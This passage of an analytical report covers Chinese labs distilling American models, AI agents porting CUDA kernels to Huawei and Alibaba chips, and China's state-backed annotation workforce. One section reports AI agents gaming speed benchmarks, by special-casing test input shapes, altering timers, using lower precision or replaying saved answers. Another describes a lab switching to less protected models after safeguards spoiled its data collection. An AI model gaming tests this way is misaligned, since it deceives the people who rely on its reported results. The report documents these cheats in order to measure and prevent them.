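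Efficiency can still help China reach a fixed goal sooner. If a laboratory needs 30,000 good agents to automate most of its coding, it benefits from needing fewer chips to run them, however many agents the Americans run. V4-Pro's prices suggest that DeepSeek has made such savings. It charges $0.0145 for a million input tokens already in its cache, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. Agents reread the same instructions and code at almost every step, so much of what they process is billed at the cached rate. For new input, though, DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI.

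## How Chinese labs use American models

A Chinese lab can use an American model without owning or renting the chips that run it. The lab can use the model to help with coding and research, to generate answers that become training data, or to score another model's answers and write tasks for it. All three uses save the lab labour, but none supplies the compute for its own experiments and training runs.

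### Assistant, teacher and grader

Nathan Lambert's hosts said that they used Claude in their work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal software for building models and to study new model designs, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Claude runs on its American provider's chips, but the Chinese labs' experiments still run on their own chips and take as long as before.

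In distillation, a lab sends many problems to another model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. The student gets worked examples of long reasoning or multi-step coding, which are expensive to commission from people. American companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Learning from the examples takes little compute. In the largest case Anthropic has reported, Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, that makes 151 billion tokens. To train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on all of them once would take

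6 × 49 billion × 151 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²² operations

or about 31 hours on 1,000 H100s. V4-Pro's initial training took more than 200 times as much. Distillation can't replace that initial training, because the student has to know a good deal before it can learn from difficult examples.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires written tasks and a grader to score the attempts. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to filter training data. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

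When another model grades the student model's attempts, the student still does most of the computing. If it makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 6.4 billion tokens on the lab's own chips. A grader that generates 100 tokens about each attempt produces only 1% as many. The grader mainly saves people's time, such as the hours that DeepSeek's core researchers reportedly spend labelling data.

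Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot reportedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. A company that does this can serve its customers with fewer chips and keep the answers as training data.

### The reported scale

OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, it described Chinese companies combining distillation with data cleaning and further training (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). It accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google has described a campaign of about 100,000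 queries to its Gemini models (Uren 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February 2026 disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
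| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

These counts mix several uses, and an exchange could be a single grade or a long piece of code. They also depend on which accounts Anthropic links to a company. In an earlier letter to lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Lawfare. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba's traffic would have had to average more than two million exchanges a day after 5 June. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day, but Anthropic may also have since linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

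The US government has largely endorsed the accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (AP, 2026). He named no companies in it (Defense One, 2026), but a State Department cable soon afterwards mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

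On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but didn't accuse it of ordering them.

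### Evidence and replies

Outsiders can't check the counts, because only the American companies hold the records. Anthropic says it identified the labs from technical data about their requests, traced some accounts to individual researchers, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but it's unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the labs they accuse.

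The agencies and Anthropic give somewhat different accounts of which Claude models Moonshot used. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models, with Opus receiving most of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the report's ten-day sample. Both accounts could be right if a small amount of Fable data was especially useful.

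None of the six companies replied to journalists' questions about the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress.

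DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said it hadn't deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the later stages of V3's initial training, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, so traces of an American model's style in a Chinese model are weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

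Some Chinese sources acknowledge the practice. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that calls distillation a "back door" that China's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who says the labs use it to avoid building their own data pipelines. Both statements come through Anthropic, which is one of the accusers. Lambert's account is more direct, but it concerns coding assistants, which a lab can use without training on their outputs.

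### What a student learns

Published experiments show that a teacher model can be very useful. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher brought the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Training on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, brought it to 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

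Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50%. Training on 59,000 examples instead raised it to 53.3%, one more correct answer on the 30-question test.

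The model can't have learned much mathematics from 1,000 examples. More likely, it learned to work through problems at length using what it already knew. An experiment with weaker models supports this. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style more than its abilities. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tests of knowledge and skills that the training answers didn't cover.

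A lab with a strong model of its own therefore gains much more from distillation than a lab with a weak one. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its experiment that improving a small model took less compute with distillation, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger initial models and more reinforcement learning.

These experiments used small student models and mostly tested school mathematics or chatbot answers. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, agent work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were.

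### How much distillation explains

The effect of the exchanges is hard to judge from their number. In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, but 150 times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues needed.

Distillation is likely to have a large effect, partly because an American model can produce better training examples on demand than Chinese labs can usually buy. It also lets a lab learn from new models soon after their release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to American performance with far less compute.

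The agencies also say that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A full account should include that cost, though DeepSeek never presented the figure as a full account.

However, a model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it. A student model can learn from Claude's examples how to debug a program, but not how Anthropic arranged Claude's training or which experiments failed. DeepSeek also couldn't have obtained efficient methods such as V4's compressed attention by collecting answers. Even the White House concedes in its memo that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

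V4-Pro did much worse relative to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private software-translation test than on competition mathematics. One would expect this if V4-Pro had learned from examples that resembled public tests, but ordinary training aimed at public benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

IFP's estimate that countering distillation might add about seven months to the American lead looks high, because seven more months would double the average lag since 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs most with new skills such as agentic coding, for which good examples are scarce, and least with the initial training run. If Chinese models fall further behind as American companies' defences improve, that would suggest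 distillation has a larger effect, but the November rule on rented chips could also widen the lag.

### An automated researcher on American chips

If a Chinese company's researchers use Claude Code to write and debug experiments, the company is in effect using an automated researcher that runs on American chips. Controls that cover only chips don't prevent this kind of access.

This use takes little computing. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges equal the output of about 1,900 agents, each writing ten tokens a second nonstop. Under the earlier assumptions about agents, about 1,500 H100s could run that many copies of a model that uses 800 billion parameters per token. China can use far more chips than that, so a shortage of chips would be a minor problem even if the answers were ten times as long as assumed. Alibaba couldn't get a model as good as Claude from its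 own chips.

Access to better automated researchers could still help Chinese labs a great deal. If they could hire as much AI labour as American labs use, and it were equally good, a fivefold American lead in compute would give a research lead of 2.4 to one under the power law, instead of five to one. The known traffic from Chinese labs to American models is far below that level, since Anthropic alone runs many times more agents for its own work.

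This calculation also qualifies Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". The teacher model runs on American chips, and training a student model on its answers takes relatively little time. The lab needs chips mainly to train a student capable enough to benefit from distillation and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

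### When the best models are out of reach

Chinese labs can't copy or use a model they can't access. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the public. OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Chinese labs would have to develop comparable capabilities themselves or wait until a public model has them.

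Restrictions on part of a model can also work. Zhipu tried to collect cyber data from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. A safeguard on one model therefore helps less if a rival offers similar abilities without it.

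Chinese labs also lack access to models that American companies keep for their own use, so they gain less from public models as automated research relies more on unreleased ones.

If Chinese labs lost all access to Claude and GPT, they would have to use their own models, which are already good enough for a lot of coding. Judging by the measured lags, a complete ban might set a lab's research tools back by roughly half a year to a year, rather than end automation there.

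The labs' behaviour suggests this gap still matters to them. Alibaba used Claude for research even though it makes its own model, Qwen, and Zhipu used Claude to prepare data for GLM. The labs might have mainly wanted Claude's answers as training data, but SenseTime's use of it to monitor training runs looks like ordinary research help. As Chinese models improve, a ban will slow these labs less, unless American models improve faster.

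### Access bans, sanctions and the law

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 came after it had stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned firms, so that rule was not enough by itself to prevent them. It may still raise Chinese labs' costs and make their access less reliable. American companies now share information about suspected distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic has made Claude's answers less useful for training other models by showing summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text.

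The agencies also suggest that companies give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This could seriously harm scientists and programmers, whose heavy use of a model may resemble a distillation campaign.

A House member introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In his memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies and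 explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren doubts that the plan will frighten Chinese labs. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

It is unclear whether distillation itself breaks American law. Copyright protects work by human authors, so a company probably cannot claim it for answers its model wrote. The answers customers receive are not obviously trade secrets either, though reasoning that a company tries to hide might be. Most leading providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, so a breach-of-contract claim is easier to make, but a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

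Anthropic alleges that the labs' suppliers used false identities or stolen payment cards, which can be illegal whether or not distillation is. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. American companies aren't in a strong position to settle this debate, because they are accused of training on other people's work without permission. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs. A law against all training on competitors' outputs would therefore apply to American companies too. Chinese labs could still train on outputs they obtained honestly if the law were aimed at fraud instead.

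## Whether AI can move software off Nvidia's CUDA

To move their programs from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, Chinese labs have to rewrite the parts that control the chip, which has been slow work for specialist engineers. AI agents can now do some of this rewriting. If they get good enough at it, China could make much better use of the chips it makes, although it wouldn't have any more of them.

### What CUDA provides

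CUDA includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Its compiler turns them into machine instructions. Nvidia also supplies libraries of finely tuned kernels and tools that show where a program goes wrong or wastes time. Blablová and Rahman point out that CUDA has had over 15 years of refinement, has a large user base and integrates closely with PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build their models. A researcher can get fast Nvidia kernels from a few lines of PyTorch without looking at the kernel code.

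Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, 12 years after CUDA. CANN has most of the same parts, but developers often complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help the companies convert their CUDA training code and keep it running.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes using CANN to run two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Combinations of features that are routine on CUDA caused crashes, and chip faults sometimes stopped the service under heavy load. Yu had to make 12 changes to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and switch off several features that should have made the models faster, but the models then worked properly.

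Other Chinese chips have their own software. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, launched a platform called SAIL in May 2026, and *MusaCoder* (2026) describes an AI model trained to write kernels for Moore Threads chips. A lab that has ported its software to Huawei's chips therefore has to redo much of the work for Alibaba's, which is a good reason to automate porting.

### Porting one attention kernel

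Attention is a good example because every leading language model uses it and it is hard to make fast. In its basic form, it calculates

output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Q has a row of d numbers for each new token, and K and V have a row for each earlier token. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the kernel uses them to average the rows of V. A fast kernel reads K and V in blocks and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table of scores, which would be enormous for a long text.

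To port this kernel from CUDA, a programmer first translates it into Huawei's language. An Ascend 910B calculates the scores in a matrix unit and the softmax in a separate vector unit. The matrix unit writes its results to the chip's main memory, and the vector unit has to load them from there (Gao, Pan and colleagues, *CANN Bench*, a test suite from Huawei, 2026). The programmer has to schedule these transfers so that neither unit waits long for the other. *AscendCraft* (2026) explains that writing Ascend kernels is harder for AI models than writing CUDA, partly because Ascend requires such explicit control and partly because there is far less public Ascend code to learn from. To make up for this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues give their model a store of Ascend knowledge (*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, 2026).

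Next, the code has to compile. Models not trained for this task used to fail almost completely. Gao and colleagues cite AscendKernelGen, a system trained on worked examples of reasoning and with reinforcement learning on real Ascend chips. With this training, the share of medium-difficulty tasks for which at least one of ten attempts produced a kernel that compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%.

A kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers. DeepSeek checks some of its kernels bit for bit against hand-written CUDA versions, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Kernels on a different chip usually can't be expected to match exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. For numbers in the common 16-bit format FP16, Gao and colleagues normally allow an average error of about 0.1% and a maximum error of about 1%. They also cite EvoKernel, a system that keeps a record of what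 worked on earlier kernels. On an Ascend version of a standard test, it raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%.

The programmer then tunes the code by choosing how large the blocks should be, where to keep them and when to load the next one. An Ascend 910B2 moves data fastest when the length of each row is a multiple of 512 bytes. A row of 1,024 16-bit numbers meets that condition, at 2,048 bytes, but a row of 1,009 doesn't, so the chip moves it more slowly. Moving data limits the speed in 63% of Gao and colleagues' test cases, and matrix arithmetic in only 11%.

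Finally, the kernel has to work as part of a whole model on many chips. One of Yu's bugs appeared only when the model was split into successive stages on different chips. It silently corrupted the output instead of causing a crash. Tests of single kernels can't catch such errors. There is little published evidence on how well AI handles this integration across thousands of chips.

### How much AI can speed up Ascend kernels

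The best-known test of AI-written kernels, KernelBench, has 250 tasks. In each, the model must write CUDA code that does the same thing as a given PyTorch program, but faster. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) extended the idea to Huawei's and Google's chips and found large differences between platforms.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AscendGYM*, gave coding agents a task closer to what a Chinese lab needs: speeding up working Ascend kernels, mostly from Huawei's own libraries. Each agent could test up to 80 versions of a kernel. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software achieved an average speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

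The best combinations of model and software did much better. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code more than doubled the speed of seven of the 17 kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra averaged a speed-up of about 1.69 times in OpenAI's Codex but only 1.05 times in Claude Code, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Small gains may also mean that Huawei's engineers had already tuned the kernels well.

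These 17 kernels are the easiest of the 48 in *AscendGYM*. The hardest group, which includes the sparse attention that DeepSeek uses, has no published results yet.

### Alibaba's 35-hour run

The most impressive claim comes from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, which describes giving the Qwen3.7-Max model an attention kernel to speed up on T-Head's M890 chip. The model had no documentation or example kernels for the chip, which it had never seen in training. It worked for about 35 hours without human help, tested 432 versions and produced a kernel ten times as fast as the original.

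According to China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes*, Qwen's early attempts ran at a third of the original kernel's speed. Its version reached 2.6 times the original speed within two hours and 5.4 times by hour five. The last big improvement came after hour 32, when Qwen redesigned the kernel again.

| Model | Speed-up of the attention kernel on Alibaba's chip | KernelBench Level 3 tasks sped up on an Nvidia H100 |
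|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.0 times | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.3 times | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 times | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.3 times | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1 times | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 98% |

If these results are right, several Chinese models can program an unfamiliar chip by trial and error, so the scarcity of public code is less of an obstacle than it seemed. But Alibaba reported all the results itself, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*.

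The tenfold figure also depends on a weak starting point. The original kernel was written in Triton, a language whose compilers can adapt one program to different kinds of chip, but Triton code may run slowly on a new chip until someone tunes it. Alibaba (2026) says in a press release that Qwen beat "the chip manufacturer's official version" tenfold, but according to the technical account, the original came from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. A tenfold gain over SGLang's general-purpose code is a good result, but much less surprising than the same gain over code by T-Head's own engineers.

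### Speed-ups that came from exploiting the test

Some reported gains are not real. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examines a kernel by GPT-5.5 that appeared to run 374 times as fast as the original, the largest speed-up in the test. The kernel was supposed to apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All the test numbers happened to be positive. GPT-5.5's code checked whether the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It failed when the input included negative numbers.

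AI agents cheat fairly often on speed tests. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test for Nvidia chips, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was using less precise numbers than the task required. Other agents altered the timer, ran work that the timer didn't measure, or saved the right answer during the accuracy check and replayed it during the speed test.

Sometimes the test is flawed. *Kevin* (2025) describes a bug in KernelBench that let a new kernel reuse the memory where the original had just stored its answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there.

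Gao and colleagues try to prevent such tricks by keeping 80 of the 100 test cases for each operation secret and by checking that the submitted kernel performed the computation. Alibaba used another AI model to look for cheating in its KernelBench runs but doesn't mention a similar check for the 35-hour run.

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Even a genuine speed-up to one kernel may make little difference to the whole model. One kernel in *AscendGYM* takes up 8.77% of a small Qwen model's computing time. By Amdahl's law, doubling that kernel's speed would make the model only 4.6% faster.

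*KernelShift* (2026) tested AI-written kernels on ordinary processors, both alone and in a complete Llama model with eight billion parameters. Alone, the kernels were 1.62 times as fast as the existing ones. In the complete model, they made reading a prompt 1.39 to 1.57 times as fast but writing an answer only 1.07 to 1.10 times as fast. The model's accuracy didn't change.

A lab therefore has to port and tune many kernels. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, most layers use 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write an answer. If each kernel took an agent 35 hours, one agent would need 38 days to port all 26, but 26 agents working in parallel would need a day and a half. Adding human specialists is much harder than adding agents. This speed is probably the main attraction of automated porting for research, because a lab that invents a new kind of attention needs new kernels before it can test the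 idea at scale.

### Inference first, training later

Chinese labs have moved further away from Nvidia for inference than for training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western chips for over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. By mid-2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

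Training is harder to port than serving a model because it needs extra kernels to work out how each parameter should change, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks. Faults also disrupt training more. If each chip fails once every 10,000 hours, a group of 16 chips serving a model fails about once every 26 days, and other groups can take over its customers. At the same rate, a training run on 10,000 chips is interrupted about once an hour, and each time all the chips may have to go back to the last saved copy of the model.

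DeepSeek has run into these difficulties. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its output from Western hardware. Yu's work shows that the V4 models now run on Ascend chips, but the traces DePue found suggest that DeepSeek started training at least one recent model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

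There has been some progress on training too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the V4 models' parameters on a large Huawei system. The team used an AI agent called AuraKernel to tune the kernels under actual training conditions. Further training like this usually takes far less compute than the initial run but needs many of the same kernels, so it is a useful step towards training such a model from scratch.

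Zhipu went further with a smaller model, saying in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, which generates pictures, entirely on Huawei chips. However, the newest Zhipu and Alibaba models that DePue could read both matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) does report that Alibaba has clusters of 10,000 of its own chips and has optimised them for both training and running Qwen. Chinese labs can clearly train some models on Chinese chips, but there is no good public evidence that any of them has trained its best recent language model that way.

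### What better software would be worth

The useful compute from a group of chips is

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used

Porting software can raise only the share of peak speed that Huawei's chips use. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents, about 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. If better software doubled the share of peak speed used and nothing else changed, Huawei's output would be worth about 7.7% of Nvidia's.

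That assumes Huawei's chips start out using the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia's. If they use 20% and Nvidia's use 40%, Huawei's useful output starts at 1.9% of Nvidia's, and doubling it would only bring it to the 3.8% implied by peak speeds.

Doubling the speed may also be impossible for some work. Blablová and Rahman calculate from DeepSeek's tests that Huawei's 910C reached about 80% of its peak speed. There should be more room for improvement in less common operations and in large clusters, where Huawei's chips have run well below their peak speed.

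A doubling would matter a lot to a Chinese lab that is short of chips, but China could get it only once. By comparison, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

### The same tools on American chips

American companies can use AI to write better kernels too. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), agents wrote attention kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were up to 1.77 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source version, though Nvidia's own library was usually faster than the agents' kernels at generating tokens. Chinese models can also help improve software for American chips. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to tune kernels for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

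Huawei probably has more to gain in percentage terms, because Nvidia's software is already good. But Nvidia makes so many more chips that a small improvement adds more compute. Doubling the useful output of Huawei's 2026 chips would add the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, while making Nvidia's chips 20% more productive would add 4.6 million. If both happened, Huawei's output would be worth 6.4% of Nvidia's, compared with 7.7% if only Huawei's chips improved.

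New Chinese models also still run on American chips very soon after release. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) describes how engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped get Alibaba's largest open model running in SGLang on the day it was released. Chinese chips would need equally fast support to become the natural choice for Chinese models.

Automated porting weakens Huang's argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology, because the work of rewriting CUDA software is one of the main sources of that dependence. If agents can do most of the rewriting in days, a Chinese lab can buy Nvidia chips now and switch to Chinese ones when there are enough of them.

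## China's state-backed data-annotation workforce

An AI agent that writes kernels can test its code by running it. Many other skills have no automatic test, so people have to show a model what good work looks like or correct what it produces. This is called data annotation or data labelling, and the Chinese government has been building an industry around it since 2024. By mid-2026 about 140,000 people were doing it in seven designated cities, but there is little sign so far that their work reaches the labs that build China's best language models.

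### What annotators do

The simplest job is labelling pictures and sound. Annotators draw boxes around the people, cars and potholes in a street scene, or split a recording into words, so that a model can learn to recognise them.

Language models also learn from answers that people write and from how people rank several answers to the same question. This work has become more specialised. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms where professionals show how they would assess a company's profitability, draft legal advice or assign work to an AI agent, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

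Annotation also includes building tasks for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a data company that builds a copy of PowerPoint for a model to practise in and hires consultants or designers to write the marking scheme. For programming tasks, data companies buy other firms' code and its history of bugs and fixes. The model gets the broken version and has to fix it.

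Training robots requires recordings of movement. At the Shanghai company AgiBot, a worker with a headset and a hand controller guides a humanoid robot as it packs popcorn into cups, while software saves the joint angles, forces and path of every movement (ECNS's *AI reshaping how people work, create, collaborate* (2026)). AgiBot says it has collected more than a million such recordings.

AI already does part of each job:

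| Work | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images and sound | Draft the labels and check other labels | Correct mistakes and handle unusual cases |
| Writing and ranking answers | Write examples and grade answers against set criteria | Write the criteria and judge specialist work |
| Building tasks with checkable solutions | Write tasks, solutions and tests | Find realistic tasks and spot tests that a model can cheat |
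| Recording robot movements | Generate simulated movements | Guide the robot or perform the movement |

Data workers interviewed by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, all said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer.

### From seven cities to 39

In May 2024 the National Data Administration, a government agency founded the year before, chose Shenyang, Baoding, Datong, Changsha, Chengdu, Hefei and Haikou to build annotation bases (MLex's *Seven Chinese cities selected to pilot AI data annotation development* (2024)). None is among China's main AI centres.

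The national policy followed in December. NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), from China's main economic planning body and three other agencies, calls for the industry to grow by more than 20% a year up to 2027, which would make it at least 1.7 times its 2024 size. The policy offers tax breaks and encourages local governments to buy annotation services and give companies vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power. It also calls for training schemes and professional certificates. In Shanghai, nearly 11,000 people earned certificates as "AI trainers" in 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI drives new career frontiers in China* (2026).

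Employment has grown faster than the industry target. The seven bases had 95,000 annotators at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s data annotation industry highlights how employment evolves with tech advancement*. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reported 140,000 in July. Unless officials changed how they count, the workforce grew by nearly half in about six months.

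Xinhua reports that the bases have produced more than 119 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At about four bytes of text per token, the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro would fill only 0.13 petabytes. The bases' output must therefore be mostly images, video and other bulky data, and we can infer almost nothing from its volume about its value to a language model.

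The government now wants better data as well as more of it. The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) proposed that models do the first round of labelling and people correct it, or that models do both. It also proposed that registered experts write data for reasoning and specialist subjects. The final version, from June, keeps this shift towards machines and experts and sets a goal of having tested datasets in key industries by the end of 2028, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

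The April draft warned cities against blindly following the trend and building the same low-level facilities. In August the agency still announced pilots in 32 more cities, bringing the total to 39 (MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026)). With so many cities competing for subsidies, duplication seems likely, though the new pilots might specialise.

### Pay and conditions

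The most detailed field research covers centres that technology companies own or tightly control, rather than the official bases. Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* draws on a five-year study of centres in communities where the government had resettled mountain villagers. Many of the workers are young mothers who start after dropping their children off at school. One community gave a large technology company three years of free rent, followed by subsidies, in exchange for jobs.

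Orders at these centres fluctuate. To keep workers from leaving when there was little to do, local governments paid them 50 yuan ($7) a day to attend training that mostly repeated basic labelling exercises. If the official bases do the same, their annotator headcounts overstate the demand for annotation.

Some of the labour has come from schools. In the Rest of World article *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, Zhou and Chen (2023) found that labelling companies were recruiting vocational students who needed an internship to graduate, often paying them less than the minimum wage. According to the article, rules from January 2022 require companies to pay interns the minimum wage, ban schools from taking commissions and forbid "simple, repetitive work", so some of the internships may have been illegal. It is unclear how common they still are, but the government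 continues to encourage colleges to teach labelling and work with labelling companies.

Recording movements for robots is tiring too. Business Today's *Humans are now training robots by doing household chores in China* describes a Beijing studio where workers wear sensors and repeat household movements. The quota is 160 recordings a day, and large screens show the workers' rankings. A student from Shanxi earned 120 yuan ($18) for a day shift in a similar job and said many people left within weeks. A woman who records movements at home for about six hours a day while looking after her child earns around 4,000 yuan ($590) a month.

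Professionals on the Alibaba and ByteDance platforms earn 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for a task that can take hours.

### How American labs buy expertise

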